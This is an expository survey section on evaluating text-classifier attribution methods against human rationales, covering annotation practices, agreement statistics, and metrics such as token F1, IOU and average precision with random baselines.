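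Nobody marked SST's rationales directly. People rated every phrase in each sentence from −2 to 2, and Carton and colleagues used a rule to turn the ratings into rationales. Working down from the whole sentence to single words, the rule keeps a phrase if its rating is more extreme than that of any smaller phrase inside it. This works well for "awesome", but it can fail with negation. If raters gave "bad" −1 and "not bad" +0.5, the rule would skip "not bad" and keep "bad" as a reason for calling the sentence positive.

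Carton and colleagues also tested how well a model can predict the label from these charged phrases alone. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, classified the sentences less accurately from the phrases than from the full text, so the unmarked words help even in short sentiment sentences.

### What they leave out

Negation is a problem for highlights because a score for each word cannot show that one word reverses another. Bastings and colleagues list this failure to reveal interactions between words among the limits of attribution methods. In "the acting is not superb", highlights on "not" and "superb" could come from a classifier that processes the negation correctly or from one that has merely learned that "not" is common in bad reviews. If most test sentences contain "superb" or "dreadful" without negation, a method can handle negation badly and still get a good average score.

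Contrast causes a similar difficulty. The SST sentence "this average little story is adorned with some awesome action photography" is labeled positive. An annotator can mark "awesome" without recording why it outweighs "average". In the toy sentence, a highlight on "superb" and "but" would lose points when compared with the annotator's highlight, "acting is superb", even though the toy classifier does use "but".

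A word's sentiment can also depend on context. *Semantic Sentiment Analysis of Twitter Data* gives the example of "small", which is praise in one tweet about a phone and criticism in another. Sarcastic tweets often express the opposite of what their words suggest. If someone writes "Great, another delay", the negative sentiment comes from the contrast between "Great" and the rest, so no single word is the right one to highlight.

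Some labels rest on the absence of evidence. A comment is polite because it contains no insult, so annotators have no particular words to mark. The annotators for *HateXplain* marked nothing in normal posts, so Resck and colleagues measured agreement only for hateful ones. Mathew and colleagues warn that hate speech classifiers may flag harmless posts merely because they mention a group that is often attacked. A developer would especially want an explanation for those mistakes, but the dataset has no human rationales for those posts.

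### Redundant evidence

Carton and colleagues looked for redundancy, as when "superb" and "brilliant" would each be enough, in human rationales from six datasets. They started with two measures. Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier gives its predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the human rationale. Then

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r)),

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x without r)).

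Sufficiency is high if the marked words alone preserve the prediction. Comprehensiveness is high if removing them weakens the prediction. Carton and colleagues rescaled both measures using the classifier's output for an empty text. Without this step, even an empty rationale would look perfectly sufficient for a classifier that labels an empty comment "no attack".

They then dropped a random 5% of the rationale's tokens, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and plotted both measures for RoBERTa as "fidelity curves". If "superb" and "brilliant" are each enough for the prediction, the rationale is still sufficient after losing one, so sufficiency falls slowly. But the dropped word is now among the unmarked words and supports the prediction by itself, so comprehensiveness falls fast.

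The opposite happens when words depend on each other. In one e-SNLI pair labeled "contradiction", the first sentence says that an adult "holds a stick" and the second that an adult is "empty-handed". The annotator marked both phrases, and neither contradicts anything alone. Dropping one phrase from the rationale removes the contradiction, so sufficiency falls fast, but adding only that phrase to the unmarked text doesn't restore the contradiction, so comprehensiveness falls slowly.

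| Tokens in the rationale | Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Slowly | Fast | SST, Zaidan's film reviews, WikiAttack |
| Dependent on each other | Fast | Slowly | e-SNLI, and MultiRC after a fast start |
| Few, and each useful | Fast | Fast | FEVER |
| Irrelevant | Slowly | Slowly | None |

WikiAttack contains Wikipedia comments, some of them personal attacks. MultiRC contains questions whose answers depend on several sentences of a passage, and in FEVER the task is to decide whether a passage supports a claim. All three tasks that classify a single text showed redundancy, the film reviews most of all. The three that compare a document with a question or claim showed less redundancy and more dependence. For FEVER, both measures fall fast. Carton and colleagues describe this pattern as a sign of irrelevant tokens, but under their own scheme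 it means that the rationale is concise.

Six datasets are too few to show that the type of task causes the difference, as Carton and colleagues acknowledge. The annotators also received different instructions, and in MultiRC and FEVER they marked whole sentences instead of words. The curves also depend on what RoBERTa learned. Still, the pattern fits what a reader has to do in each task.

Redundancy makes agreement with people harder to interpret. If the annotator marked "superb" and the classifier relied on "brilliant", a faithful highlight scores zero, though most readers would find it convincing. This must happen often in Zaidan's reviews. The original annotators marked about 9% of the text, but when DeYoung and colleagues asked for all the evidence in 50 reviews, annotators marked 19%. Redundancy can also help a method, because a text with many good reasons gives it many chances to highlight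 one.

### One phrase or the overall tone

Charged words affect sentiment and toxicity labels differently. Bastings and colleagues note that the dominant sentiment decides a film review's label, whereas a single toxic phrase makes a whole comment toxic. Roughly, if each phrase were scored for sentiment or toxicity, the sentiment label would depend on the sum of the scores and the toxicity label on the highest score.

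When a comment is toxic only because of one insult, an attribution method that doesn't highlight the insult has failed. Polite words elsewhere in the comment don't cancel it. In a long review, the highest-scoring word is only part of the evidence, and a negative word like "thin" counts against a positive one like "superb".

When a comment contains two insults, either one can be enough for the classifier to label it an attack. Carton and colleagues show a WikiAttack comment in which the annotator marked one attack and missed another. The marked words alone fully preserved the prediction, but removing them lowered the classifier's probability by only 0.001, because the other attack was still there.

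The labels for toxic language can also be less clear than "positive" and "negative". *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) examined 597 posts from *HateXplain* on which its classifier disagreed with the official label. Two researchers judged the official label problematic in 335. Some posts labeled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and the line between "offensive" and "hateful" was inconsistent. For such posts, the human rationale may justify a label that other readers would reject.

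### How far results carry over

Text length alone can change how well a method works. Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on a pair of artificial tokens, then checked whether each method ranked those tokens as the two most important. For a BiLSTM, gradient times input placed 76% of these tokens in the top two on SST-2, but only 35% on the longer IMDB reviews. When the cue was a single token, the same method found it every time on both datasets. For BERT, the score for the L2 norm of the gradient fell much less with the paired tokens, from 99% to 87%. Some methods are therefore less affected by longer texts, but a perfect result with one decisive word doesn't show which ones.

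Atanasova and colleagues also got their worst overall results on the full reviews and suspected that length was the reason. Their experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of training set size, because they trained on only 1,399 reviews, compared with 549,367 sentence pairs.

The ranking of methods can also change with the task. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, gradients and LIME on the same type of network. On film reviews, attention agreed best with the human rationales and LIME did little better than random scores. On e-SNLI, LIME was clearly the best of the three. A method's result on one kind of text, good or poor, therefore may not hold on another.

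A result on SST-2 is reasonable evidence about other short texts in which single words determine the label, such as brief product reviews. It is weaker evidence about full reviews, where the passages supporting the label are longer and more redundant, and weaker still about tasks that require comparing passages. The clinical trial reports that DeYoung and colleagues included average 4,761 tokens, and the original annotators marked little more than 1% of those tokens as evidence. That evidence is a finding about a particular treatment and outcome, and a method that is good at picking out single words like "superb" may well miss it.

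## How do people mark the words that matter, and how far do they agree?

A highlight on "superb" agrees with the human rationale only if the annotators marked "superb" too. The rationale depends on the text, the instructions the annotators received, who they are and how researchers combine their answers.

### What annotators do

In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked crowdworkers to read sentences from film reviews, choose between "positive", "negative" and "no sentiment", and then click every word that supported their choice. Most rationale datasets give annotators the official label and ask them to justify it. Jakobsen and colleagues avoided this because people are bad at explaining other people's choices, and because annotators from different backgrounds may disagree about the label itself.

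Other studies use different procedures. For *HateXplain*, Mathew and colleagues had three people label each post. If the majority called it hateful or offensive, two or three people marked the words that justified that label. The researchers couldn't always send a post back to the people who had labelled it, so some annotators justified a label that others had chosen. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), annotators checked claims against five pieces of evidence, and marked words before they chose a label. They also annotated three items again weeks later, to test whether they agreed with themselves.

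Annotators may mark words, phrases or whole sentences. In *ERASER*, the marked evidence consists of whole sentences in most datasets and phrases in the film reviews. The rules for e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, also restrict where annotators can mark words. If the sentences contradict each other, annotators must mark at least one word in each. If the pair is neutral, they may mark words only in the second sentence, so highlighting a word in the first counts as wrong even if the model relied on that word.

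Small changes in the instructions can change the rationale. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, gave crowdworkers 100 sentences from SST-2 and 100 commonsense questions, always with the official label, and varied the instructions. When asked for words that "support" the sentiment, workers marked 36% of an average sentence, and about a fifth of the marked words were function words such as "the". Asking for "parts" instead of "words" made no clear difference. Workers gave longer rationales when the example annotations covered whole phrases than when they covered only the essential words. They gave the shortest rationales when asked to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the label.

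In the toy sentence, the phrase examples would encourage an annotator to mark "the acting is superb", while the removal instruction would encourage them to mark only "superb". A method that picks out single words would score better against the second rationale. Chiang and Lee found that the measured plausibility of some attribution methods changed with the instructions. They criticise *ERASER* for not specifying the instructions given to annotators for the rationales that its developers collected.

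Some annotators are also careless. On the commonsense questions, workers with an approval rate above 80% on the crowdsourcing site left about 17% of their annotations empty, although the instructions warned that the researchers would reject empty annotations. Workers with a rate above 95% left only about 1.7% empty, but some of them marked just the first word, or function words at random. Chiang and Lee eventually chose reliable workers by hand.

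### Enough evidence or all of it

A rationale is sufficient if it contains enough evidence for a reader to arrive at the label, and comprehensive if it contains all the evidence. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) requires rationales to be sufficient and compact, where compact means that every marked word is necessary. Senior annotators score each rationale on both criteria and send weak ones back for correction. After three rounds, the researchers discard any that still don't meet the criteria.

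A rationale cannot be both compact and comprehensive when the evidence is redundant. For "The acting is superb and the music is brilliant", a compact rationale includes only one of the adjectives, while a comprehensive one includes both.

Scoring against an incomplete rationale can penalise a method for finding real evidence. If a classifier uses two adjectives in a text but the annotator marked only "superb", an accurate method will highlight both, and half of its highlight will count as wrong. A less accurate method that finds only "superb" will get a perfect score.

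DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller rationales for film reviews, which give a rough idea of how large this penalty can be. In the validation reviews, the fuller rationales cover 19.10% of the text and the original ones cover 7.45%. If the fuller rationales contain the original ones, a highlight that matches the fuller ones exactly would have only 39% of its words inside the original ones. The same calculation gives 31% for the clinical trial reports.

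Missed evidence does not explain all of this gap. Annotators who looked for all the evidence marked about 12 passages per review instead of 8, but their passages also averaged 12.8 tokens instead of 6.6. Some of the extra words probably only complete a phrase. DeYoung and colleagues say that recall, the share of human-marked words that a method finds, directly measures completeness only when the human rationales are comprehensive.

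### How far annotators agree

Two annotators who each mark a few words in a long text will agree on most words simply because both left them unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *HateBR* (2021), which describes a collection of Brazilian Instagram comments, explains it as agreement beyond what one would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

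Suppose one annotator marks "acting is superb" in the nine-word toy sentence and another marks only "superb". They agree on seven of the nine words, so pₒ is 0.78. If they had placed the same numbers of marks at random, both would mark a given word with probability 3/9 × 1/9, and both would skip it with probability 6/9 × 8/9. These probabilities add up to a pₑ of 0.63, which gives a κ of 0.40.

DeYoung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.712 for film reviews and 0.743 for e-SNLI, and describe agreement as substantial or better on all the datasets they measured. However, for these two datasets they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the same annotator, which raises the figure. The film reviews had two annotators, who on average had each marked 98.9% of the majority's words, which suggests that a word entered the majority rationale only if both had marked it. In the toy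 example, the majority rationale would be "superb". The second annotator matches it perfectly and the first has a kappa of 0.40 with it, so the average is 0.70, although the kappa between the two annotators is only 0.40. On the film reviews, about three in ten of the words that one annotator marked were missing from the majority rationale.

For hate speech, *Disagreeing Rationales* reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is

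α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it can handle any number of annotators and missing answers. For rationales it is 0.49 in *HateXplain* and 0.62 in HateBRXplain, a dataset of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Of the words that at least one annotator marked, the share that annotators had in common averaged 35% in *HateXplain* and 67% in HateBRXplain.

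A reader's background, beliefs and values affect whether they find a phrase offensive much more than whether they read "superb" as praise. Mathew and colleagues note that some words that are slurs when outsiders use them are everyday language within the community they refer to. In 919 of their roughly 20,000 posts, the three annotators chose three different labels, so they could hardly have agreed on the reasons.

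Hostility can also be implicit. *Disagreeing Rationales* describes a post that welcomes girls to the Boy Scouts because they can bring the boys sandwiches. The post contains no slur, and five people who rated how plausible a model's highlight for it was gave scores ranging from 1 to 4 out of 5. For a post with an explicit slur, all five gave a 3 or a 4.

Some important words are recognisable only to people who know the culture. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) includes a Hindi post that says roughly that whoever feels offended may comment, since dogs are allowed to bark. A native speaker marked "dogs" and the expressions for taking offence and barking, while three large language models identified only "dogs".

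But annotators can reach high agreement on hate speech. Rehman and colleagues first measured agreement of 61% to 80% on rationales for posts in Hindi, Telugu and English. After they gave the annotators further guidance and had them mark the posts again, overall kappa was between 0.81 and 0.85. The annotators may have come to see the posts more clearly, or they may have learned a shared convention. If so, an attribution method that matches their rationales fits the guidelines but may not match what other readers would mark.

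| Dataset | Measure | Agreement on rationales | Who was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Kappa | 0.85 | Research team with existing rationales |
| Posts of Rehman and colleagues | Kappa | 0.81–0.85 | Three trained annotators, after marking again |
| e-SNLI | Kappa | 0.74 | Each of three annotators with their majority |
| MultiRC | Kappa | 0.73 | Research team with existing rationales |
| Zaidan's film reviews | Kappa | 0.71 | Each of two annotators with their majority |
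| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | Kappa | 0.62 | Research team with existing rationales |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Kappa | 0.62 | Each of three crowdworkers with their majority |
| HateBRXplain | Alpha | 0.62 | Two experts |
| HateXplain | Alpha | 0.49 | Two or three crowdworkers |

Ranking the datasets by these numbers is risky because of the differences in the last column. For instance, experts chose between two labels for HateBRXplain, while crowdworkers chose between three for HateXplain.

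### Whose rationales the models match

Jakobsen and colleagues tested whether disagreement depends on annotators' demographics. They recruited people from six groups, defined by age (below 36 or above 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). After exclusions, 744 people remained, and each annotated about ten texts. The texts were 480 customer-review sentences from the DynaSent dataset, 263 sentences from SST-2 and 500 commonsense questions from CoS-E. One person from each group annotated each text.

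The annotators often disagreed even on the labels. All six chose the same label for only 209 of the customer review sentences, 152 of the film review sentences and 161 of the questions. Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only on these texts, so that differences in the marked words would not simply reflect different labels. White annotators' rationales were on average the most similar to those of other groups. Young Black annotators agreed least with the others, especially on sentiment.

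The researchers then trained 16 transformer models, all related to BERT or similar in design, and computed highlights with attention rollout and LRP. They measured the overlap with each group's rationales mainly by token F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined size of the two sets. On the sentiment datasets, the models' highlights generally matched older and white annotators best. With LRP, the highlights were closer to the older group within each ethnicity, except among white annotators on SST-2, where they were closer to the younger group. There were no large differences between groups on the commonsense questions. A model that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily match that group's rationales well.

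Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that the training texts may reflect the language of some age groups more than others. How much each group marked could also explain part of the pattern. They set the size of each model highlight to the average share of words that the group marked. A random highlight of that size has an expected F1 close to that share, so groups that marked more would tend to score higher by chance. On SST-2, older Black annotators marked 32% of the words and young Black annotators 25%. Across both sentiment datasets, the older group marked more than the younger group of the same ethnicity, except among white annotators on SST-2, which is also the exception in the models' results. The average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054, small enough for such differences to matter.

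Larger models predicted labels slightly better but tended to agree less with the human rationales. With attention rollout, the negative correlation between size and agreement was significant on all three datasets. With LRP, it was significant only on the customer reviews, and the correlation was positive on the commonsense questions. The gaps between groups neither grew nor shrank with size. Distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, had somewhat higher agreement overall. DistilRoBERTa, for example, scored 0.36, compared with an average of 0.29 for all 16 models. For most distilled models, however, the gaps between groups were no smaller.

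These results are not enough to conclude that larger models use less human-like evidence. An average F1 of 0.29 is about what random highlights of this length would score, since the annotators marked around 30% of the words. The attribution methods may also work less well on larger networks. Attention rollout, for example, multiplies more matrices when a model has more layers.

### Merging several annotators

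Researchers usually need one rationale per text, so they have to merge the annotators' marks. *Disagreeing Rationales* includes a *HateXplain* post that attacks people who support immigration. Two annotators called it hateful and one called it offensive. The table shows what they marked and the results of merging their marks in three ways.

| Words | Annotator 1 (hateful) | Annotator 2 (offensive) | Annotator 3 (hateful) | Majority | Union | Graded weight |
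|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | Yes | Yes | Yes | In | In | 1 |
| illegal | Yes | No | Yes | In | In | 0.67 |
| liberal | Yes | Yes | No | In | In | 0.67 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | No | Yes | No | Out | In | 0.33 |

The majority rationale has the same six words as the first annotator's. It leaves out "idiot", which only the person who chose "offensive" had marked. That word is an insult but doesn't refer to a protected group, so it may be why the two labels differed. A majority vote therefore discards the minority's reason as well as its label.

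The union keeps all nine words that anyone marked, including those marked by a careless click. Graded weights preserve the difference between a word that everyone marked and one that a single person marked. If a third of the annotators marked "idiot", a method that highlights it gets no credit under the majority rule, full credit under the union and a third under graded weights. With two annotators, a word that one of them marked has a weight of 0.5, so researchers who use the majority rule have to decide how to break the tie. *Disagreeing Rationales* also reports training models with random words and with the entire text as rationales.

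Mathew and colleagues turned graded weights into a target for a model's attention, which has to add up to 1 over the whole text. If mᵢ is the average mark for word i, its target weight is

exp(mᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ/τ).

A lower temperature τ makes the target favour marked words more strongly. A word that everyone marked gets 2.7 times the weight of an unmarked one at τ = 1, and about 55 times the weight at τ = 0.25. Mathew and colleagues chose τ using validation data.

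### Reading times instead of marks

Eye-tracking uses a camera to record where readers look while they do the task, without asking them for reasons. Software then calculates how long they spent on each word. This gives every word a continuous score, so researchers can rank the words, which yes-or-no marks don't allow.

*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) uses two existing collections of eye-tracking recordings. In ZuCo, 12 people read 400 sentences from film reviews. In the other, seven people labelled 392 sentences as positive or negative. The recordings include how many times a reader's eyes stopped on a word, how long the first stop lasted, the total time spent on the word, and the time spent returning to it. In "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", "mesmerizing" took up 33% of the total reading time, "achieves" 23%,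 and "often" and "poetry" 16% each.

Zhao and colleagues compared these times with the attention weights of a simple sentiment classifier. The readers' four highest-scoring words in a sentence overlapped with the classifier's by about 50% on ZuCo and 40% on the other collection, more than with random weights. Readers and classifier both favoured adjectives. Among the three words that ZuCo readers looked at longest, adjectives were about twice as common as in the sentences overall, but nouns and adverbs were also about 1.5 times as common. Readers have to work out what a sentence is about before they can judge its sentiment.

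Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, compared reading times with marked words in a question-answering task, where the rationale was the passage containing the answer. They used ordinary webcams to track 126 readers in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German, and calculated each word's share of the reading time. They measured agreement with ROC-AUC, the probability that a marked word has a higher score than an unmarked one, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Reading times scored about 0.6 in English and Spanish and 0.7 in German, so they carried only limited information about which words were marked. LRP applied to the question-answering models scored between 0.67 and 0.96.

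Even so, Brandl and colleagues found that comparing attribution methods against reading times ranked them in a similar order to comparing them against marked rationales. Gaze may therefore help compare methods where nobody has marked rationales, but the result comes from questions with a short answer in the text and may not hold for sentiment.

People can look at a word for a long time without treating it as a reason for their answer. They spend longer on long, rare or confusing words, and they often skip short ones like "but" and "not" that can reverse a sentence's meaning. In Brandl and colleagues' data, reading time correlated negatively with accuracy, from −0.23 in English to −0.54 in German, which suggests that reading time partly measures difficulty. A reader of the toy sentence might pause at "thin", wonder what is wrong with the plot, and still call the review positive because the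 acting is superb. The pause would appear in the recording, but the reader wouldn't mark "thin" as a reason for the label.

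## How is the match between highlights and the words people mark measured?

A human rationale is usually a set of words, while an attribution method gives every token a number. Researchers can take the method's top-ranked tokens and compare them with the rationale as two sets of words, or they can score the whole ranking. The toy sentence, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", is short enough to calculate all the common measures by hand. Its human rationale is "acting is superb". The toy classifier's Shapley values rank the tokens as "superb" (2.5), "but" (0.5), "acting" (0.3), "plot" (0.2), the second "is" (0.1), three words with a score of 0, and "thin" (−1).

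### Counting shared words

Token precision is the share of highlighted tokens that the annotator marked. Token recall is the share of the annotator's tokens that the highlight contains. If A is the highlight and B the human rationale, then

precision = |A ∩ B| / |A|,  recall = |A ∩ B| / |B|.

Token F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

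The top three tokens are "superb", "but" and "acting". Two of them are among the three words in the rationale, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

Ranking by absolute score moves "thin" up to second place, so the top three become "superb", "thin" and "but". F1 falls to 0.33, which is no better than chance. If R of a text's N tokens are marked, k randomly chosen tokens have an expected F1 of 2kR / (N(k + R)), which is also 0.33 here.

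Against an annotator who marked only "superb", the signed top three has an F1 of 0.5, because two of the three highlighted words now count as wrong. The two annotators also have an F1 of 0.5 with each other, so a method that copied one of them perfectly would score only 0.5 against the other. In *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues found that individual annotators had an average F1 of 0.80 with the majority rationale on film reviews and 0.62 on yes-or-no questions, even though each annotator's own marks counted towards the majority.

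### Matching whole passages

DeYoung and colleagues also score whole passages. They consider an exact match too strict a requirement, since one extra word rarely changes what a passage means. Instead they borrow intersection-over-union, or IOU, from computer vision. For two spans, meaning unbroken runs of tokens,

IOU = tokens in both spans / tokens in either span.

A highlighted span counts as a match if its IOU with any human span is more than 0.5. Span F1 is the F1 score calculated from matched spans instead of shared tokens.

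The signed top three consists of three separate one-word spans. "Superb" and "acting" each cover one of the rationale's three words, for an IOU of 0.33. Nothing matches, so span F1 is 0. The implausible highlight "acting is" would have an IOU of 0.67 and a perfect span F1. This measure disadvantages attribution methods because they score each token separately and can easily skip a small word in the middle of a phrase.

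Token F1 and span F1 can change in opposite directions. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that selects some words and classifies the review from those words alone. The model had a token F1 of 0.322 and a span F1 of 0.012 when trained without human rationales. Training it on human rationales lowered token F1 to 0.285 but raised span F1 to 0.124.

"IOU F1" can also refer to different calculations. *Disagreeing Rationales* defines IOU over the complete sets of tokens and converts it with the formula 2 · IOU / (1 + IOU). This always equals token F1. For the signed top three, IOU is 2/4 and both measures are 0.67. But the paper's published scores for the two measures are far apart, at 0.120 and 0.411 for one hate speech model, so the IOU F1 scores probably come from the 50% threshold that it also describes. The wording of that threshold can matter too, because the toy highlight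 has an IOU of exactly 0.5 over complete token sets, which passes "at least half" but fails "more than half".

### Scoring the whole ranking

Average precision needs no cut-off. It goes down the ranking, takes the precision at each token that the annotator marked, and averages these values:

AP = (1/R) Σ i / nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the rank of the i-th marked token. In the signed ranking, the marked words are in first, third and fifth place, so average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3 = 0.76. In the absolute ranking, they are in first, fourth and sixth place, which gives (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/6)/3 = 0.67.

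Both rankings score 1 against the annotator who marked only "superb", because both put "superb" first and words ranked below the last marked word don't affect the score. The signed ranking would score 0.83 against an annotator who marked "acting" and "superb" but not the "is" between them. Annotators' habit of marking complete phrases therefore lowers a method's score even when the method finds the important words.

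Atanasova and colleagues evaluate a method on a dataset by calculating average precision for each text and taking the mean, known as mean average precision (MAP). A review of 800 tokens therefore counts as much as a tweet of 20. Texts with no marked words have to be left out because R is 0.

DeYoung and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves down the ranking. One way to calculate the area is with the *average_precision_score* function in scikit-learn, a machine learning library. It multiplies each increase in recall by the precision at that point and adds up the results. If no tokens have tied scores, recall rises by 1/R at each marked token and stays the same everywhere else, so the sum equals the average precision defined above.

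Other software joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which can be too optimistic according to the scikit-learn documentation. For the signed ranking, straight lines give a lower score, 0.71 instead of 0.76, but they can inflate the score when tokens are tied. If a method gave all nine tokens the same score, the step-by-step sum would be 0.33, but a straight line from a starting precision of 1 would give 0.67. A version of LIME that sets many coefficients to zero can produce such ties. The blog post *The scikit-learn AUPRC implementation is wrong (or at least overly optimistic), apparently* quotes a study by Chen and colleagues, which found that ten popular tools for this calculation, used in more than 3,000 published studies, ranked classifiers differently.

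The choice between F1 and AUPRC can also change a conclusion. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports correlations between the measures across about ten ways of training hate speech classifiers. Token F1 and IOU F1 had a correlation of 0.78 on *HateXplain* and 0.90 on the Brazilian dataset HateBRXplain. The correlations were 0.50 and 0.65 between token F1 and AUPRC, and only 0.01 and 0.35 between IOU F1 and AUPRC. Ten setups are too few for precise estimates, but a training method that scores best on one measure may not score best on another.

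### What a random ranking scores

A random ranking gets an average precision well above zero, and on short texts also well above the share of tokens that are marked. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, shows this with a list of five items, two of them relevant. The mean average precision over the ten possible orders is 0.593. Many researchers would have used 2/5, or 0.40, as the baseline. Resta (2012), in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*, had already derived a closed formula for search engines. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, prove a closed formula that also covers lists cut off after k items.

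The proof is short when the ranking covers the whole text. Position n holds a marked token with probability R/N. If it does, each of the n − 1 positions above it holds one of the other marked tokens with probability q = (R − 1)/(N − 1). The expected precision at that position is therefore

(1 + (n − 1)q) / n = 1/n + q(1 − 1/n).

Average precision adds up these values over all positions, each multiplied by R/N, and divides the total by R. Each position thus has a weight of 1/N. With H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, the random floor is

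H/N + (R − 1)/(N − 1) · (1 − H/N).

For the toy sentence, N is 9, R is 3 and H is 2.83, so the floor is 0.31 + 0.25 · 0.69 = 0.49, while the share of marked words is 0.33. The floor is higher because the precision at a marked token always includes that token itself, which raises precision a lot near the top of a short list. Bestgen found that the gap between the floor and the share was below 0.01 for lists of at least 600 items.

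One sentence is very weak evidence, even though the signed ranking's 0.76 is well above 0.49. Three marked words can occupy 84 different sets of positions in a ranking of nine, and 9 of those sets score at least 0.76, so a random ranking would do as well about 11% of the time. Manzhos and colleagues also derive the variance of random scores, which lets researchers judge how far above the floor a result has to be. Over a whole dataset, the fluctuations mostly cancel out. When Atanasova and colleagues measured the floor with random token scores, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.001 on each of their datasets.

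Their floors were 0.573 on tweets, 0.297 on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI and 0.079 on Zaidan's film reviews. The formula gives 0.56, 0.28 and 0.07 if we put in each dataset's average number of tokens and marked tokens. These values are slightly too low because we applied the formula once to the averages instead of calculating a floor for each text and averaging the results.

Much of the high floor on tweets comes from neutral tweets, whose rationales usually cover nearly every word. For positive and negative tweets alone, the floor calculated from Resck and colleagues' averages is only about 0.38.

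The floor can also differ between two versions of one dataset. On the same collection of film reviews, random scores had an AUPRC of 0.259 in DeYoung and colleagues' experiments, more than three times Atanasova and colleagues' figure. DeYoung and colleagues used fuller rationales, which cover about 19% of the text. This could explain most of the gap, since the formula gives 0.20 for reviews marked that heavily. The rest may come from how they calculated the area or prepared the texts.

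### Subtracting the floor

Raw scores from different datasets are not comparable when their random baselines differ this much. On the commonsense questions in *ERASER*, a gradient method had an AUPRC of 0.585, which would be impressive on film reviews, but scoring words at random gave 0.594.

Feng and Karmaker (2023), in *Joint upper & expected value normalization for evaluation of retrieval systems*, propose a correction for search engines that also works for highlights. If a score is at or above the floor, they subtract the floor and divide by the remaining range:

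corrected score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

A perfect ranking then scores 1, and random rankings score 0 on average. On the toy sentence, the signed ranking's score falls from 0.76 to 0.52 and the absolute ranking's score falls from 0.67 to 0.35.

The table shows the correction applied to Atanasova and colleagues' results for gradient times input on BERT, where each token's score is either the L2 norm or the mean.

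| Dataset | Random floor | L2 norm, raw | L2 norm, corrected | Mean, raw | Mean, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.573 | 0.774 | 0.47 | 0.620 | 0.11 |
| e-SNLI | 0.297 | 0.624 | 0.47 | 0.356 | 0.08 |
| Zaidan's film reviews | 0.079 | 0.193 | 0.12 | 0.118 | 0.04 |

With the L2 norm, the raw score is 0.15 higher on tweets than on e-SNLI, but the corrected scores are the same. The mean version on tweets and the L2 version on e-SNLI both have a raw score of 0.62, but the first is barely better than chance, while the second is nearly halfway between chance and a perfect ranking.

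These corrected figures use dataset averages, because the floors of the individual texts are not published. It is better to correct each text before averaging, as Feng and Karmaker do with search queries. The correction cannot change which of two methods scores higher on a given text, but it changes how much that text counts in the average, because dividing by a small remaining range magnifies differences. A tweet with 15 of its 16 tokens marked has a floor of 0.95, so its corrected score depends entirely on where a method ranks the one unmarked token. If the method ranks it first, average precision is 0.84 and the formula gives −2. Feng and Karmaker avoid such extreme values by dividing by the floor instead whenever a score falls below it, which gives −0.11. A text with every token marked has no remaining range and should be left out.

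The correction matters most when methods perform close to chance. Feng and Karmaker compared eight ranking methods on search queries, using nDCG, a different ranking measure. Correcting the scores changed whether a difference between two methods was statistically significant in 46 of 140 comparisons on the 1,000 queries where the methods improved least on a random order, and in none on the 1,000 queries where they improved most.

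Untrained networks make a useful second baseline, because a network can beat a random ranking before it has learned anything. Atanasova and colleagues applied the same attribution methods to networks with random parameters. For a BiLSTM, the L2 norm of the gradient scored 0.410 on e-SNLI without training and 0.502 with it. A random ranking scored 0.297, so more than half of the trained network's lead over random was present before training. On film reviews, the scores were 0.106 without training and 0.108 with it. Perhaps the design of the network favours certain positions in a text, and people mark words there more often. Untrained networks can also score below random, as the gradients of an untrained BERT did on e-SNLI, with 0.255.

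Neither baseline corrects for disagreement between annotators. If two people rarely mark the same words, no method can score close to 1 against both of them, so a corrected score of 0.47 may be nearer to the best possible result on one dataset than on another.

### How many tokens to keep

Token F1 can rise or fall as the cut-off includes more tokens. For signed highlights of one to five tokens, it is 0.50, 0.40, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.75. Highlighting the entire sentence gives 0.50, which is higher than the 0.40 for the top two tokens.

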